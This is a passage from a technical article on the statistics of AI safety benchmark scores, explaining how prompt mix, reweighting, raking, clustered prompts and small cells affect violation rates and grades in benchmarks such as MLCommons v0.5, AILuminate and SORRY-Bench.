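| Hate | 0.5% | 4% | 3.91% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1% | 5% | 3.60% |

Hate still has the higher raw score, by 0.31 points. Cell rates contribute −0.91 points to this difference, which correctly makes hate look better, but mix contributes +1.22 points. A developer who worked on the category with the worst raw score would wrongly choose hate.

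The exact split is partly a convention. The part due to cell rates is −0.99 points at the persona mix for hate and −0.82 at the mix for child sexual exploitation. Kitagawa treats the two groups symmetrically by averaging their mixes, which gives −0.91. In the main example, this part is zero under any of these choices.

A bigger limitation is that the method adjusts only for the factors the analyst includes. Keiding and Clayton recount an example from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who compared deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from other men's death rates. National rates for each age predicted 301 deaths, but 341 doctors died, so doctors seemed less healthy than other men. However, doctors lived mostly in towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and the countryside, the prediction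 rose to 392, and doctors looked fairly healthy.

Adjusting a benchmark for persona alone could go wrong in the same way. The cell for hate prompts from malicious users combines interaction types with very uneven numbers of prompts. If a model does worse on some types than others, its rate for the cell also depends on the mix of types. Kitagawa's formula, applied only to personas, would count that effect as a difference in cell rates. Westergaard advised subdividing until the result stops changing. That is a good test, but a benchmark may have too few prompts to subdivide that far.

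### When the weights change the comparison

Using the same weights for both categories removes the difference in persona mix. The choice of weights matters only if category and persona interact.

If category and persona don't interact, each cell rate is the sum of a baseline, a category effect and a persona effect. Averaging over personas with common weights adds the same persona term to both category scores, so the term cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. In raw scores, each category has its own weights, so the persona terms may not cancel.

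In the invented table without an interaction, privacy is 4 points worse than hate for both personas. In the one with an interaction, privacy is 4 points better than hate for typical users but 12 points worse for malicious ones. Here is the gap between the categories for four mixes of users.

| Malicious share | Privacy minus hate, no interaction | Privacy minus hate, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
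| 0% | 4 points | −4 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 10.4 points |

All four figures in the last column are correct, each for a different mix of users, so no further analysis of the same responses can show which is the real gap. Privacy is safer than hate for a service with few malicious users, equally safe when 25% of users are malicious, and much less safe when most are. The weights can also change which of two models ranks higher.

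Cramer and Appelbaum (1980, *Nonorthogonal Analysis of Variance*) use a similar example to argue for stricter language. They reserve "main effect" for an effect that is the same at every level of the other factors. They call an average over effects that differ a "marginal effect", and see no particular reason to weight those effects equally. Most software and textbooks use "main effect" for both, but the distinction is useful in a benchmark report because "privacy is 4 points worse than hate" sounds like a consistent difference even when privacy is the safer category for one of the personas.

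Therneau gives an example from a sample of 7,874 people aged 50 or over in a Minnesota county. Men had higher levels of a blood protein than women, and the difference tended to grow with age. Averaged over the ages in the sample, the difference was 0.39 units. With equal weight on five age groups, it was 0.59. People aged 90 or over made up 1.3% of the sample but received 20% of the weight in the second calculation. Therneau calls 0.59 the correct answer to "a rather odd question", because no real population has that many very old people.

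Weighting personas equally could be just as odd. If one user in a thousand is malicious, an equal-weight mean estimates the score for a mix of users that no ordinary chatbot will have. It may still be useful to a developer who cares equally about performance for each group.

### Interactions in points, ratios and odds

Because interactions depend on the scale, a result in percentage points may not carry over to the odds that many statistical models use. The odds are the violation rate divided by the rate of non-violations. Keiding and Clayton credit Bartlett (1935) with defining "no interaction" as equal odds ratios. Logistic regression, the most common model for yes/no outcomes, uses the same definition.

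The following rates are invented so that the odds of a violation are twice as high in category B for both personas.

| Persona | Category A | Category B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 2 |
| Malicious | 4.0% | 7.7% | 3.7 points | 2 |

A logistic regression would find no interaction here, but the gap between the category scores is 0.8 percentage points when 10% of users are malicious and 2.1 when half are. The weights can therefore affect a difference in percentage points even when there is no interaction in odds.

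Therneau finds the same thing in data from a factory experiment on soldering defects, using a model with no interactions on a logarithmic scale. The difference in average defects between two of the settings was 1.39 when conditions were weighted as they occurred in the data and 1.55 when they were weighted equally.

Reporting odds ratios between category scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose category A has violation rates of 10% and 90% for two personas, and category B has 30.8% and 97.3%. The odds ratio is 4 for each persona. With equal weights, the category scores are 50% and 64%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.8. Keiding and Clayton trace this property of odds ratios to a 1951 paper by Simpson. The discrepancy is small when violations are rare. In the earlier table, the odds ratio between the equal-weight scores is 1.97, very close to 2.

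Averaging the log odds would preserve the ratio of 4 whatever the weights, but Therneau admits never having reached a working understanding of what such an average represents. An average rate is easier to interpret because it is the number of violations to expect per hundred prompts with the stated mix.

A similar problem affects ratios of rates, including the v0.5 grades. Vidgen and colleagues grade a hazard mainly by comparing the model's score with a reference model's score on the same prompts. The mix of prompts cancels out if the tested model's rate is the same multiple of the reference rate in every cell. Keiding and Clayton quote the statistician Yule making this point about death rates in 1934. If the multiples differ, the grade depends on the mix, even though both models face the same prompts.

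For example, suppose that in both hazards the reference model has the invented rates used earlier, 0.5% and 4%, and the tested model has rates of 1% and 1.8%.

| Hazard | Reference score | Tested model's score | Ratio | v0.5 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3.91% | 1.78% | 0.46 | Moderate-low risk |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2.77% | 1.52% | 0.55 | Moderate risk |

A model earns the moderate-low grade if its score is at most half the reference score. The tested model qualifies on hate but not on child sexual exploitation, even though each model has the same cell rates for both hazards. Child sexual exploitation gets the worse grade despite having the lower violation rate. The overall v0.5 grade is the worst grade on any hazard, so the mix in one category can determine the grade for the whole benchmark.

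### What a raw score is good for

Raw scores are exact for the released mix of prompts but don't estimate the violation rate for any other mix. With the invented rates, a hate score of 3.91% means that about 1,065 of 27,250 responses were violations. Anyone with the labelled responses can reproduce the figure without classifying users or agreeing on weights.

*Direct and Indirect Standardization*, a section of a biostatistics textbook, defends unadjusted disease rates on similar grounds. These rates measure how many new cases an area has relative to its population. A retirement community with a high cancer rate does have more patients to treat, but the rate is poor evidence that something in the local environment causes cancer, because the residents are older. A team can likewise use a benchmark's raw score to estimate how many violating responses its reviewers will have to read, but the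 score is much weaker evidence about which hazard the model handles worst.

A developer can also use raw scores to compare two versions of a model on the same file, because the weights stay fixed and a change in the score reflects a change in the labelled responses. But a large cell can hide a change in a small one. If the violation rate for typical users rose twentyfold in both hazards, from 0.5% to 10%, the score for child sexual exploitation would rise from 2.77% to 6.11%, but the hate score would rise only from 3.91% to 4.16%.

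Comparisons between versions of a benchmark are riskier because the file changes. If a new version of v0.5 kept the hate fragments but used only enough group names to produce 1,330 prompts from malicious users, the hate score in the main example would fall from 3.91% to 2.77%, even though the model was no safer.

A raw score also doesn't estimate how often real users will see violations. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not match real use closely, because they had no reliable data on AI harms. Nothing in the way they built the file suggests that 97% of real requests about hate come from malicious users. A well-chosen target mix would correct the weights, but the prompts in a cell could still differ from what those users actually write.

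Keiding and Clayton report Kitagawa's warning that no single summary can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. For a benchmark, this means publishing the rate and the prompt count for each cell beside the raw score. A reader who knows that a model's violation rate was 0.5% on 720 prompts in one cell and 4% on 26,530 in another can calculate any of the three means.

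## Reweighting a score to a stated target

Even with the rate and prompt count published for each cell, an analyst still has to decide which mix of prompts the headline score should describe. The analyst does this by choosing target weights, the share that each cell should contribute to the score, which add up to 100%. It is best to fix the weights before seeing any results, because someone who tries several sets can keep the one that makes a favoured model look better.

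### Choosing the weights

There are four common targets.

| Target | Reason to use it | Main objection | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released mix | Anyone can reproduce the score, and it is usually the most precise | The mix may be an accident of how the builders made the prompts | Prompt counts |
| Equal cells | Small groups count as much as large ones | No real population has this mix, and splitting a level changes the score | A defence of the list of levels |
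| Expected use | The score estimates how often users will see violations | Rare hazards almost vanish, however serious they are | A labelled sample of real requests |
| Severity of harm | The worst harms count most | People disagree about how much worse they are | A scale with justified ratios |

Yu and colleagues argue for taking expected use into account. For each of four categories of harm, they take the share of requests that a model fails to refuse and multiply it by how common the category is in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. Two of their four published products don't match their formula, so the last column here recalculates all four.

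| Category | Requests not refused | Share of WildChat requests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The failure rates differ by at most a factor of 9, but the products differ by a factor of about 800. (Yu and colleagues print 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, which reverses the order of the two.) The mean of the four failure rates is 10.4% with equal weights and 15.4% with WildChat shares as weights, which give sexual content 86% of the weight.

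Weighting only by expected use can hide a change in safety that few people would call small. With the same numbers, if the model stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, the use-weighted mean would rise only from 15.4% to 16.1%.

Good evidence on how people use a product is also hard to get. The best evidence would be a random sample of requests to that product, labelled with the benchmark's own factors. Vidgen and colleagues note that private companies hold most data of this kind, and Ghosh and colleagues thought users' privacy made it almost impossible to build AILuminate from recorded prompts. A developer may therefore be able to estimate the weights for its own product when an outside evaluator can't.

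Estimating a rare persona's share of requests takes a very large sample. If malicious users send one request in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 requests will contain about 10 of theirs, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true share from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Labelling errors can distort the estimate even more. A labeller who wrongly marks 1% of harmless requests as malicious would add about 100 false cases to the 10 real ones, making the estimated share about 11 times too high.

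Severity weights don't need usage data, but they require a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. A weighted mean depends on the ratios between levels, which even a justified ranking doesn't provide. Suppose model A violates on 1% of severe prompts and 5% of mild ones, while model B violates on 2% of both. If severe violations count twice as much as mild ones, B has the better score. At three times they tie, and at ten times A is better.

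Severity weights may also change a score very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports error rates on questions about building rules, with weights of 3 for life-safety questions, 2 for compliance and 1 for general questions. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, though they could have changed it by about 17%. In 87 of 95 runs, the interval for the difference between weighted and unweighted rates included zero. The weights had little effect because the errors were spread fairly evenly over the three levels.

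An analyst can weight each category by use multiplied by severity, which is close to the engineering definition of risk that Yu and colleagues recommend. With the WildChat shares, a self-harm violation would have to count about 120 times as much as a sexual-content violation for the two categories to have equal weight. People would disagree about whether that ratio is acceptable, but this method makes it explicit.

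For a public benchmark not tied to a particular product, equal weights seem the easiest to defend, provided the publisher also releases the cell rates. A company deciding whether to release a product has more reason to weight cells by expected use, with a separate limit for each severe hazard so that a low weight cannot hide a failure.

### Post-stratification

Once the weights are fixed, the calculation is short. Let w(c) be the target weight of cell c and r(c) its violation rate:

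reweighted score = Σ꜀ w(c) × r(c)

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification because the analyst weights the groups (strata) after collecting the data. The target-weight means in the previous section, such as the 0.85% for hate with 90% typical users, are examples.

Typical users supply 2.6% of the hate prompts in v0.5 but get 90% of the weight after reweighting, so each response to their prompts counts about 34 times as much as it does in the raw score. Each response to a malicious user's prompt counts about a tenth as much.

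Vidgen and colleagues used the method themselves to check their automatic judge. Human annotators labelled 660 responses that the judge had flagged as unsafe and 660 that it had not. The judge was right on 54.2% of the first group and 86.7% of the second, or 70.4% overall. But it had flagged only 4.8% of all the responses, so half-and-half was the wrong mix. Reweighting gives 0.048 × 54.2% + 0.952 × 86.7% = 85.1%. (They print 85.6%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

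Fixed weights are also useful when some results are missing. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 attacks on the software that lets AI models act as agents, groups its cases into families. For direct comparisons, it scores each family on a common set of cases but weights the families by their sizes in the full benchmark. A family that loses many cases therefore keeps its weight in the overall score. A family with no eligible cases gets "n/a" rather than zero.

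### Raking when only the totals are known

Post-stratification needs a weight for every cell. An analyst often knows the totals for each factor, such as the share of malicious users and the share of French requests, but not the share of malicious users writing in French. Raking finds weights that match those totals.

*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) traces raking to Deming and Stephan in 1940. The analyst scales the cells to match the totals for one factor, then rescales them to match the totals for the next. Rescaling disturbs the match on the first factor, so the analyst repeats the cycle until the weights settle. *RAILS* (2025), which weights volunteers in a US health research programme, notes that raking can handle several factors without a full cross-classification.

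Here is an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts. The targets are 90% typical users, 10% malicious users, 80% English and 20% French.

| Cell | Prompts | After matching persona | After matching language | Final weight per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, English | 100 | 450 | 670 | 704 |
| Typical, French | 100 | 450 | 195 | 196 |
| Malicious, English | 700 | 87.5 | 130 | 96 |
| Malicious, French | 100 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

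All four totals now match, but malicious users writing in French have only 0.4% of the weight. That share comes from the prompt file, not from any measurement of users, because raking keeps the original association between factors (the odds ratio). The malicious prompts in this file are mostly English, so using the raked weights means assuming that malicious users mostly write in English.

*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) describes raking as finding the least dispersed weights that meet the chosen totals. This is a sensible way to avoid extreme weights, but the weights of individual cells can still be wrong.

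The error matters only if persona and language interact in percentage points. Suppose the violation rates are 0.5% for typical users in English, 1% for typical users in French, 4% for malicious users in English and 20% for malicious users in French. The raked score is 1.01%. But the true share of requests that come from malicious users in French could be anywhere from 0% to 10% with the same totals, which would put the score between 0.95% and 2.5%.

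Raking may barely change a result. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes panels of simulated survey respondents whose demographic shares were up to 5.4 points off target. Raking moved a summary score from 17.56 to 17.71 under one answer format and from 10.64 to 10.60 under another. The paper rightly treats this as evidence about that summary only, because matching each demographic total separately can't supply missing information about combinations of demographic traits.

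### The cost in precision

If the prompts are independent and the weights are fixed, the variance of a reweighted score is:

variance = Σ꜀ w(c)² × r(c) × [1 − r(c)] / n(c)

where n(c) is the number of prompts in the cell. The weight enters as a square, so a large weight on a small cell is expensive.

In an invented category, 950 prompts come from malicious users and have a 20% violation rate, and 50 come from typical users and have a 10% violation rate. The table shows the category's score for the same 1,000 responses under three sets of weights.

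| Weight on typical users | Score | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (released mix) | 19.5% | 1.3 points | 17.0% to 22.0% | 1,000 |
| 50% (equal cells) | 15.0% | 2.2 points | 10.7% to 19.3% | 190 |
| 90% (expected use) | 11.0% | 3.8 points | 3.5% to 18.5% | 62 |

With 90% of the weight on 50 prompts, the interval is three times as wide as for the released mix. The last column gives the effective number of prompts, 1 / Σ꜀ [w(c)² / n(c)], which a builder can calculate before running any models. For this target, it is about 62.

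The formula understates the uncertainty when a cell has no observed violations, because r(c) × [1 − r(c)] is then zero. 50 prompts without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If the cell has a weight of 90%, that could add more than 5 points to the score.

Treating near-copies as independent prompts overstates precision. The v0.5 cell for hate prompts from malicious users has 26,530 prompts built from 65 fragments. At a violation rate of 4%, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points if every prompt is independent and 2.4 if only the fragments are independent. The true standard error is probably between these values, and an analyst can estimate it by resampling whole fragments instead of prompts.

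The formula also leaves out judging errors, which Ghosh and colleagues think are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in AILuminate's scores. A judge's mistakes in one small cell have little effect on a raw score, but they have a much larger effect when that cell is given a large weight.

### Trimming weights and merging cells

When the interval is too wide, an analyst can accept some bias in exchange for precision. Trimming puts a ceiling on the weights and gives the excess to other cells. Continuing the example with a 90% target:

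| Ceiling on the typical-user weight | Score | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 0 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 75% | 12.5% | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 15.0% | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. A ceiling of 75% lowers it slightly, while a ceiling of 50% gives the narrowest interval but centers it on the wrong number. The bias is the weight moved times the difference between the cell rates, which in the last row is 0.4 × (20 − 10) = 4 points. An analyst who trims because a cell has little data doesn't know that difference well, so the trimmed score should appear next to the untrimmed one, with the ceiling stated.

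Merging replaces two cells with one and adds their target weights. Suppose the 50 typical-user prompts consist of 40 in English with 3 violations and 10 in French with 2 violations, and typical users are equally likely to write in either language. Keeping the cells separate gives a typical-user rate of 13.75% and a category score of 14.4%, with a standard error of 6 points. Merging them gives a typical-user rate of 10% and a category score of 11%, with a standard error of 3.8 points.

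If the observed rates are right, merging has lowered the score by 3.4 points because English prompts dominate the merged cell. The merged score's total error is still smaller, at 5.1 points against 6 without merging. Merging adds no bias when the cells have the same true rate or when their prompts are already in the target proportions. The safest way to choose which cells to merge is by their content, before looking at the results. Partial pooling instead moves a small cell's rate only part of the way towards its neighbours'.

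### The overall score

The same problem arises when combining category scores into one overall score. The hate category contains 63% of the v0.5 prompts, so it has 63% of the weight in a pooled score. Vidgen and colleagues' published reference rates show the effect.

| Hazard | Reference rate | Share of prompts | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.9% | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| Hate | 1.3% | 63.2% | 14.3% |
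| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.3% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.7% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Mean | | 1.16% | 1.09% |

The published overall figure is 1.2%, which fits the prompt-weighted mean. It can't be the equal-category mean, which would be below 1.14% even if every category rate had been rounded down as far as possible. The rates for different hazards may come from different candidate models, so neither mean necessarily describes a single model.

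The two means are close only because the hate rate happens to be near the average. They respond very differently to changes.

| Invented change | Prompt-weighted mean | Equal-category mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16% | 1.09% |
| The hate rate doubles to 2.6% | 1.98% | 1.27% |
| The rate for sex-related crimes doubles to 6.0% | 1.30% | 1.51% |

Vidgen and colleagues based a model's official v0.5 grade on its worst category grade, rather than an average, to reduce the risk of overstating safety. They also considered using its most frequent or best category grade. Five of the 13 models they tested got the worst overall grade, high risk, although two of them did better on at least one hazard.

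A worst-category rule prevents a large category from outweighing a small one, but it is sensitive to chance. If each hazard independently had a 10% chance of getting too harsh a grade through noise, the chance of at least one error would be 52% with 7 hazards and 72% with 12. The overall grade also doesn't reflect improvement outside the worst category.

Ghosh and colleagues take the opposite approach in AILuminate v1.0 and grade a system by comparing its pooled percentage of violating responses with that of a reference system. The pooled percentage equals the mean of the category scores because each of the 12 hazard categories has 1,000 prompts. The two will differ if a later version changes the number of prompts in one category or if some categories lose more responses than others.

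Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 1% of prompts in every hazard. A model has the same rate in 11 hazards but a rate of 4% in the twelfth. Its pooled score is 1.25%, which earns a Good grade, although its grade on the twelfth hazard alone is Poor. If MLCommons then wrote 2,000 more prompts for that hazard, the pooled score would rise to 1.64% and the grade would drop to Fair, even though the model had not changed. Averaging the 12 hazard scores would keep the overall score at 1.25%.

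Readers need the category grades whether the overall grade is pooled or taken from the worst category, because the pooled grade can hide one bad hazard and the worst-category grade can hide 11 good ones. Ghosh and colleagues publish a grade for each hazard. They give the overall grade so that nontechnical users can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system.

### Reweighting in three studies

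*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reweighted scores because a check had removed some of its questions. A language model rewrote the questions in three ordinary benchmarks (conversation, common sense and programming) in the style of 1,200 personas, and the check removed any rewritten question that no longer contained the information needed to answer it. Easy questions can pass such a check more often than hard ones, which would make the remaining set too easy.

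Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, for a score of 65%. If 90% of the easy questions remain but only 60% of the hard ones, the score on the remaining questions is 70%. To guard against this, Truong and colleagues sorted the original questions into 10 groups by difficulty, measured as the average performance of their 10 test models. They then weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. In the example, this weighting would restore the score to 65%.

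After these corrections, the average scores of the best and worst quarters of personas differed by 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on the three benchmarks, so the persona mix could clearly matter. These gaps are between writing styles, not between weighted and unweighted scores, so they don't show how large the difficulty correction was. The study's averaging over personas also has a weakness, because each persona counts in proportion to how many of its questions survived, which gives less influence to styles that were hard for the model to imitate.

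In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They grouped questions that a model treats similarly, then measured how evenly the model's performance was spread over the groups. They then removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, targeting those most similar to others. Removing questions is a crude form of reweighting in which every question has a weight of one or zero.

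Removing questions produced statistically significant shifts in accuracy on the uneven benchmarks, including the medical benchmark PubMedQA, but rarely on the even ones. The pattern held when Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed the same share of questions from every benchmark, and the shifts grew little once that share passed about 30%. An uneven benchmark's score therefore depends more on its mix of questions. The method is better for diagnosis than for setting official weights because the groups depend on the model, so two models could end up with scores for different mixes.

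They also looked at individual subjects. On college physics, the larger of two Qwen models scored 69.6% and the smaller 58.8%, but the smaller did better on special relativity (71.4% against 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% against 66.7%). Enough weight on those two subjects would reverse the ranking. However, these percentages match 5 against 4 correct answers out of 7 on special relativity and 5 against 4 out of 6 on electromagnetism, so each reversal may come down to one question.

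*Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers, such as systems that detect disease in X-rays, rather than chatbots. In one example, a classifier finds 95% of the cases in a large subgroup and 10% of those in a small one. If the large subgroup contains 90% of all cases, the classifier finds 86.5% overall. If the two subgroups count equally, the figure falls to 52.5%.

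To test this on real data, Maxson and colleagues compared scores on full test sets with scores on the largest and smallest subgroups. On one collection of datasets, the full score correlated at 0.985 with the score on the largest subgroup and 0.789 with the score on the smallest, a gap of 0.196. Weighting the subgroups more equally cut the gap to 0.047. When they had to predict each case's subgroup, the gap was 0.129.

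That last result is relevant to benchmarks without persona labels, where an analyst could have a classifier predict the persona behind each prompt and use the predictions in the weights, but should expect only part of the benefit. In this study, better classifiers generally produced more accurate weights.

Reweighted scores fell where the small subgroups were harder and rose where they were easier, as with some hospital X-rays and hate-speech posts. Maxson and colleagues explain that the weights "change the estimand" and aren't meant to lower scores. A reweighted harm score is therefore not necessarily more cautious than the original. In v0.5, where malicious users dominate most categories, moving weight to typical users would usually make models look safer.

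### Empty cells and unrepresentative prompts

The v0.5 category for suicide and self-harm has no prompts from malicious users, so it has no rate for them to weight. If the target gives these users 10% of the weight, a common shortcut is to drop the empty cell and scale up the other weights until they add up to 100%. This assumes that the missing rate equals the weighted average of the observed ones. That assumption needs a defence, because malicious users drew more violations than typical users in most other hazards.

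Raking can fail when some cells are empty. In v0.5, all the prompts from vulnerable users are about suicide and self-harm. If an analyst wants vulnerable users to have 10% of the weight and suicide and self-harm to have 5%, no set of weights can satisfy both targets. Raking only multiplies existing counts, so empty cells stay empty and the procedure never converges.

Weights also can't correct a cell that is a poor sample of what it represents. In the human check of the v0.5 judge, for example, annotators found violations in 54.2% of the flagged responses and 13.3% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the full set gives a violation rate of 0.048 × 54.2% + 0.952 × 13.3% = 15.3%, more than three times the judge's 4.8%.

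Vidgen and colleagues didn't sample the 660 unflagged responses at random, but chose them to match the flagged ones by hazard and model. Models with many flagged responses are therefore over-represented, which probably pushes the estimate up, and hate makes up about 20% of the sample instead of 63%. The 15.3% estimate could therefore be well off. Adding hazard and model to the weights would help, because the full count for each combination is available.

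Reweighting cannot correct for differences that are missing from the prompt file. The malicious users in v0.5 write correct English and use no jailbreaks. Even if an analyst gives them the same share of weight that malicious users have in real traffic, the score will not cover malicious users who write imperfect English or use jailbreaks until someone writes prompts for them.

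## Estimating thin cells and deciding where to add prompts

A target weight can make a score depend heavily on a cell with few prompts, so the analyst needs to know how precise that cell's estimate is. SORRY-Bench has 10 prompts for each combination of category and rewording. If a model commits no violations on 10 independent prompts, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 26%. With 1,000 prompts, this upper limit is 0.3%.

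These figures are one-sided 95% upper limits. At the limit, a model would have only a 5% chance of a clean result on n prompts:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 prompts, 3/n is a good approximation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation to find how many prompts a test needs. A model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on 299 prompts. If the true rate is 0.1%, getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Comparing two models takes far more. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

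The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small counts. The comparison below includes it and three alternatives, all two-sided 95% intervals.

| Method | 0 violations in 10 | 3 violations in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 28.5% | 10.9% to 61.0% |

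Wilson's method avoids a zero-width interval by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide.

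However, they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, and harm benchmarks often have rates near zero. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no violations on 100 prompts, so the normal-approximation interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. The extra width of Clopper–Pearson seems worthwhile for a claim that a rate is below some limit.

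Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, don't help either, because resampling ten zeros always gives zero. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against them for samples below 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15, so it would leave every SORRY-Bench cell blank. A very wide interval seems more useful than a blank, since it stops readers from treating the cell as safe.

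### Prompts that share a source

All these intervals assume that prompts are independent. The 26,530 hate prompts from malicious users in v0.5 come from 65 sentence fragments, and a model that fails on one version of a fragment is more likely to fail on others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between fragments. It ranges from 0 (no similarity within fragments) to 1 (all prompts from a fragment get the same result).

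*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For clusters of m prompts each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of prompts = n / design effect

The hate cell has 26,530 prompts, about 408 per fragment. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 41.7, so these prompts are equivalent to about 640 independent ones. The 720 hate prompts from typical users come from 35 fragments, about 21 per fragment. At the same ρ, they are equivalent to about 240 independent prompts, so the larger cell has 37 times as many prompts but less than three times as much information.

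The value of 0.1 is an assumption. The next table shows the effective number of prompts for other values, rounded to two figures.

| Cell | Prompts | Fragments | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, malicious | 26,530 | 65 | 5,200 | 640 | 220 | 65 |
| Hate, typical | 720 | 35 | 600 | 240 | 100 | 35 |
| Child sexual exploitation, malicious | 1,330 | 65 | 1,100 | 450 | 190 | 65 |

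At a 4% violation rate, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error for the large hate cell from 0.12 to about 0.8 percentage points.

The formula also assumes clusters of equal size, which v0.5 doesn't have. With unequal clusters, m should be the size-weighted average cluster size (Σm² / Σm), which is larger than the plain average. If 20 of the 65 fragments supplied 1,000 prompts each and the other 45 shared the rest equally, the effective number would fall from 640 to about 330.

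Correlations above 0.1 do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones. This correction applies to estimates of a single rate. When two models answer the same prompts, the shared prompts make the estimated difference between the models more precise.

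SORRY-Bench has the same issue one level up, because the 210 prompts in a category are 21 versions of the same 10 requests. If the correlation ρ between versions of a request is 0.3, the 210 prompts give about as much information as 30 independent ones.

An analyst who has the scored responses doesn't have to assume a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the similarity within clusters from the data. But these require a reasonable number of clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they also produce unreliable intervals in small samples. If there are no violations, both the clustered and ordinary standard errors are zero.

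Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the upper-limit formula, because Clopper–Pearson requires a whole number of independent trials. The recommended alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each fragment has its own violation rate, drawn from a common distribution. If a model had no violations on the 720 typical-user prompts, the upper limit would be 0.4% assuming independence, about 0.8% with a beta-binomial model and a correlation of 0.1, and 1.2% with the effective number in the Clopper–Pearson formula.

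Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur describes a safety test of Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Four in 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of flagged prompts. The published figures don't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

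### Pooling a thin cell with related cells

Even when prompts are independent, the interval for 3 violations in 10 is about 11% to 60%. An analyst can narrow it by borrowing information from related cells, which also guards against mistaking chance variation for real differences between cells. If a model had a true violation rate of 4% in all 924 SORRY-Bench cells, about six cells would still show three or more violations in 10, and a reader looking for the worst cells would pick those six.

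Partial pooling moves each cell's rate toward the average of a group. It takes four steps, shown here with invented rates:

1. The analyst chooses a group of related cells, such as all cells with malicious users.
2. The analyst estimates the average true rate in the group and how much true rates vary between cells. Suppose the average is 4% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points.
3. A distribution called Beta(1, 24) has this average and spread. It carries the same information as 25 extra prompts with one violation.
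4. The analyst adds the cell's own x violations in n prompts, which gives a pooled rate of (1 + x) / (25 + n).

| Violations in the cell | Own rate | Pooled rate | Weight on the cell's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11.4% | 29% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 24.8% | 80% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 30% | 29.4% | 98% |

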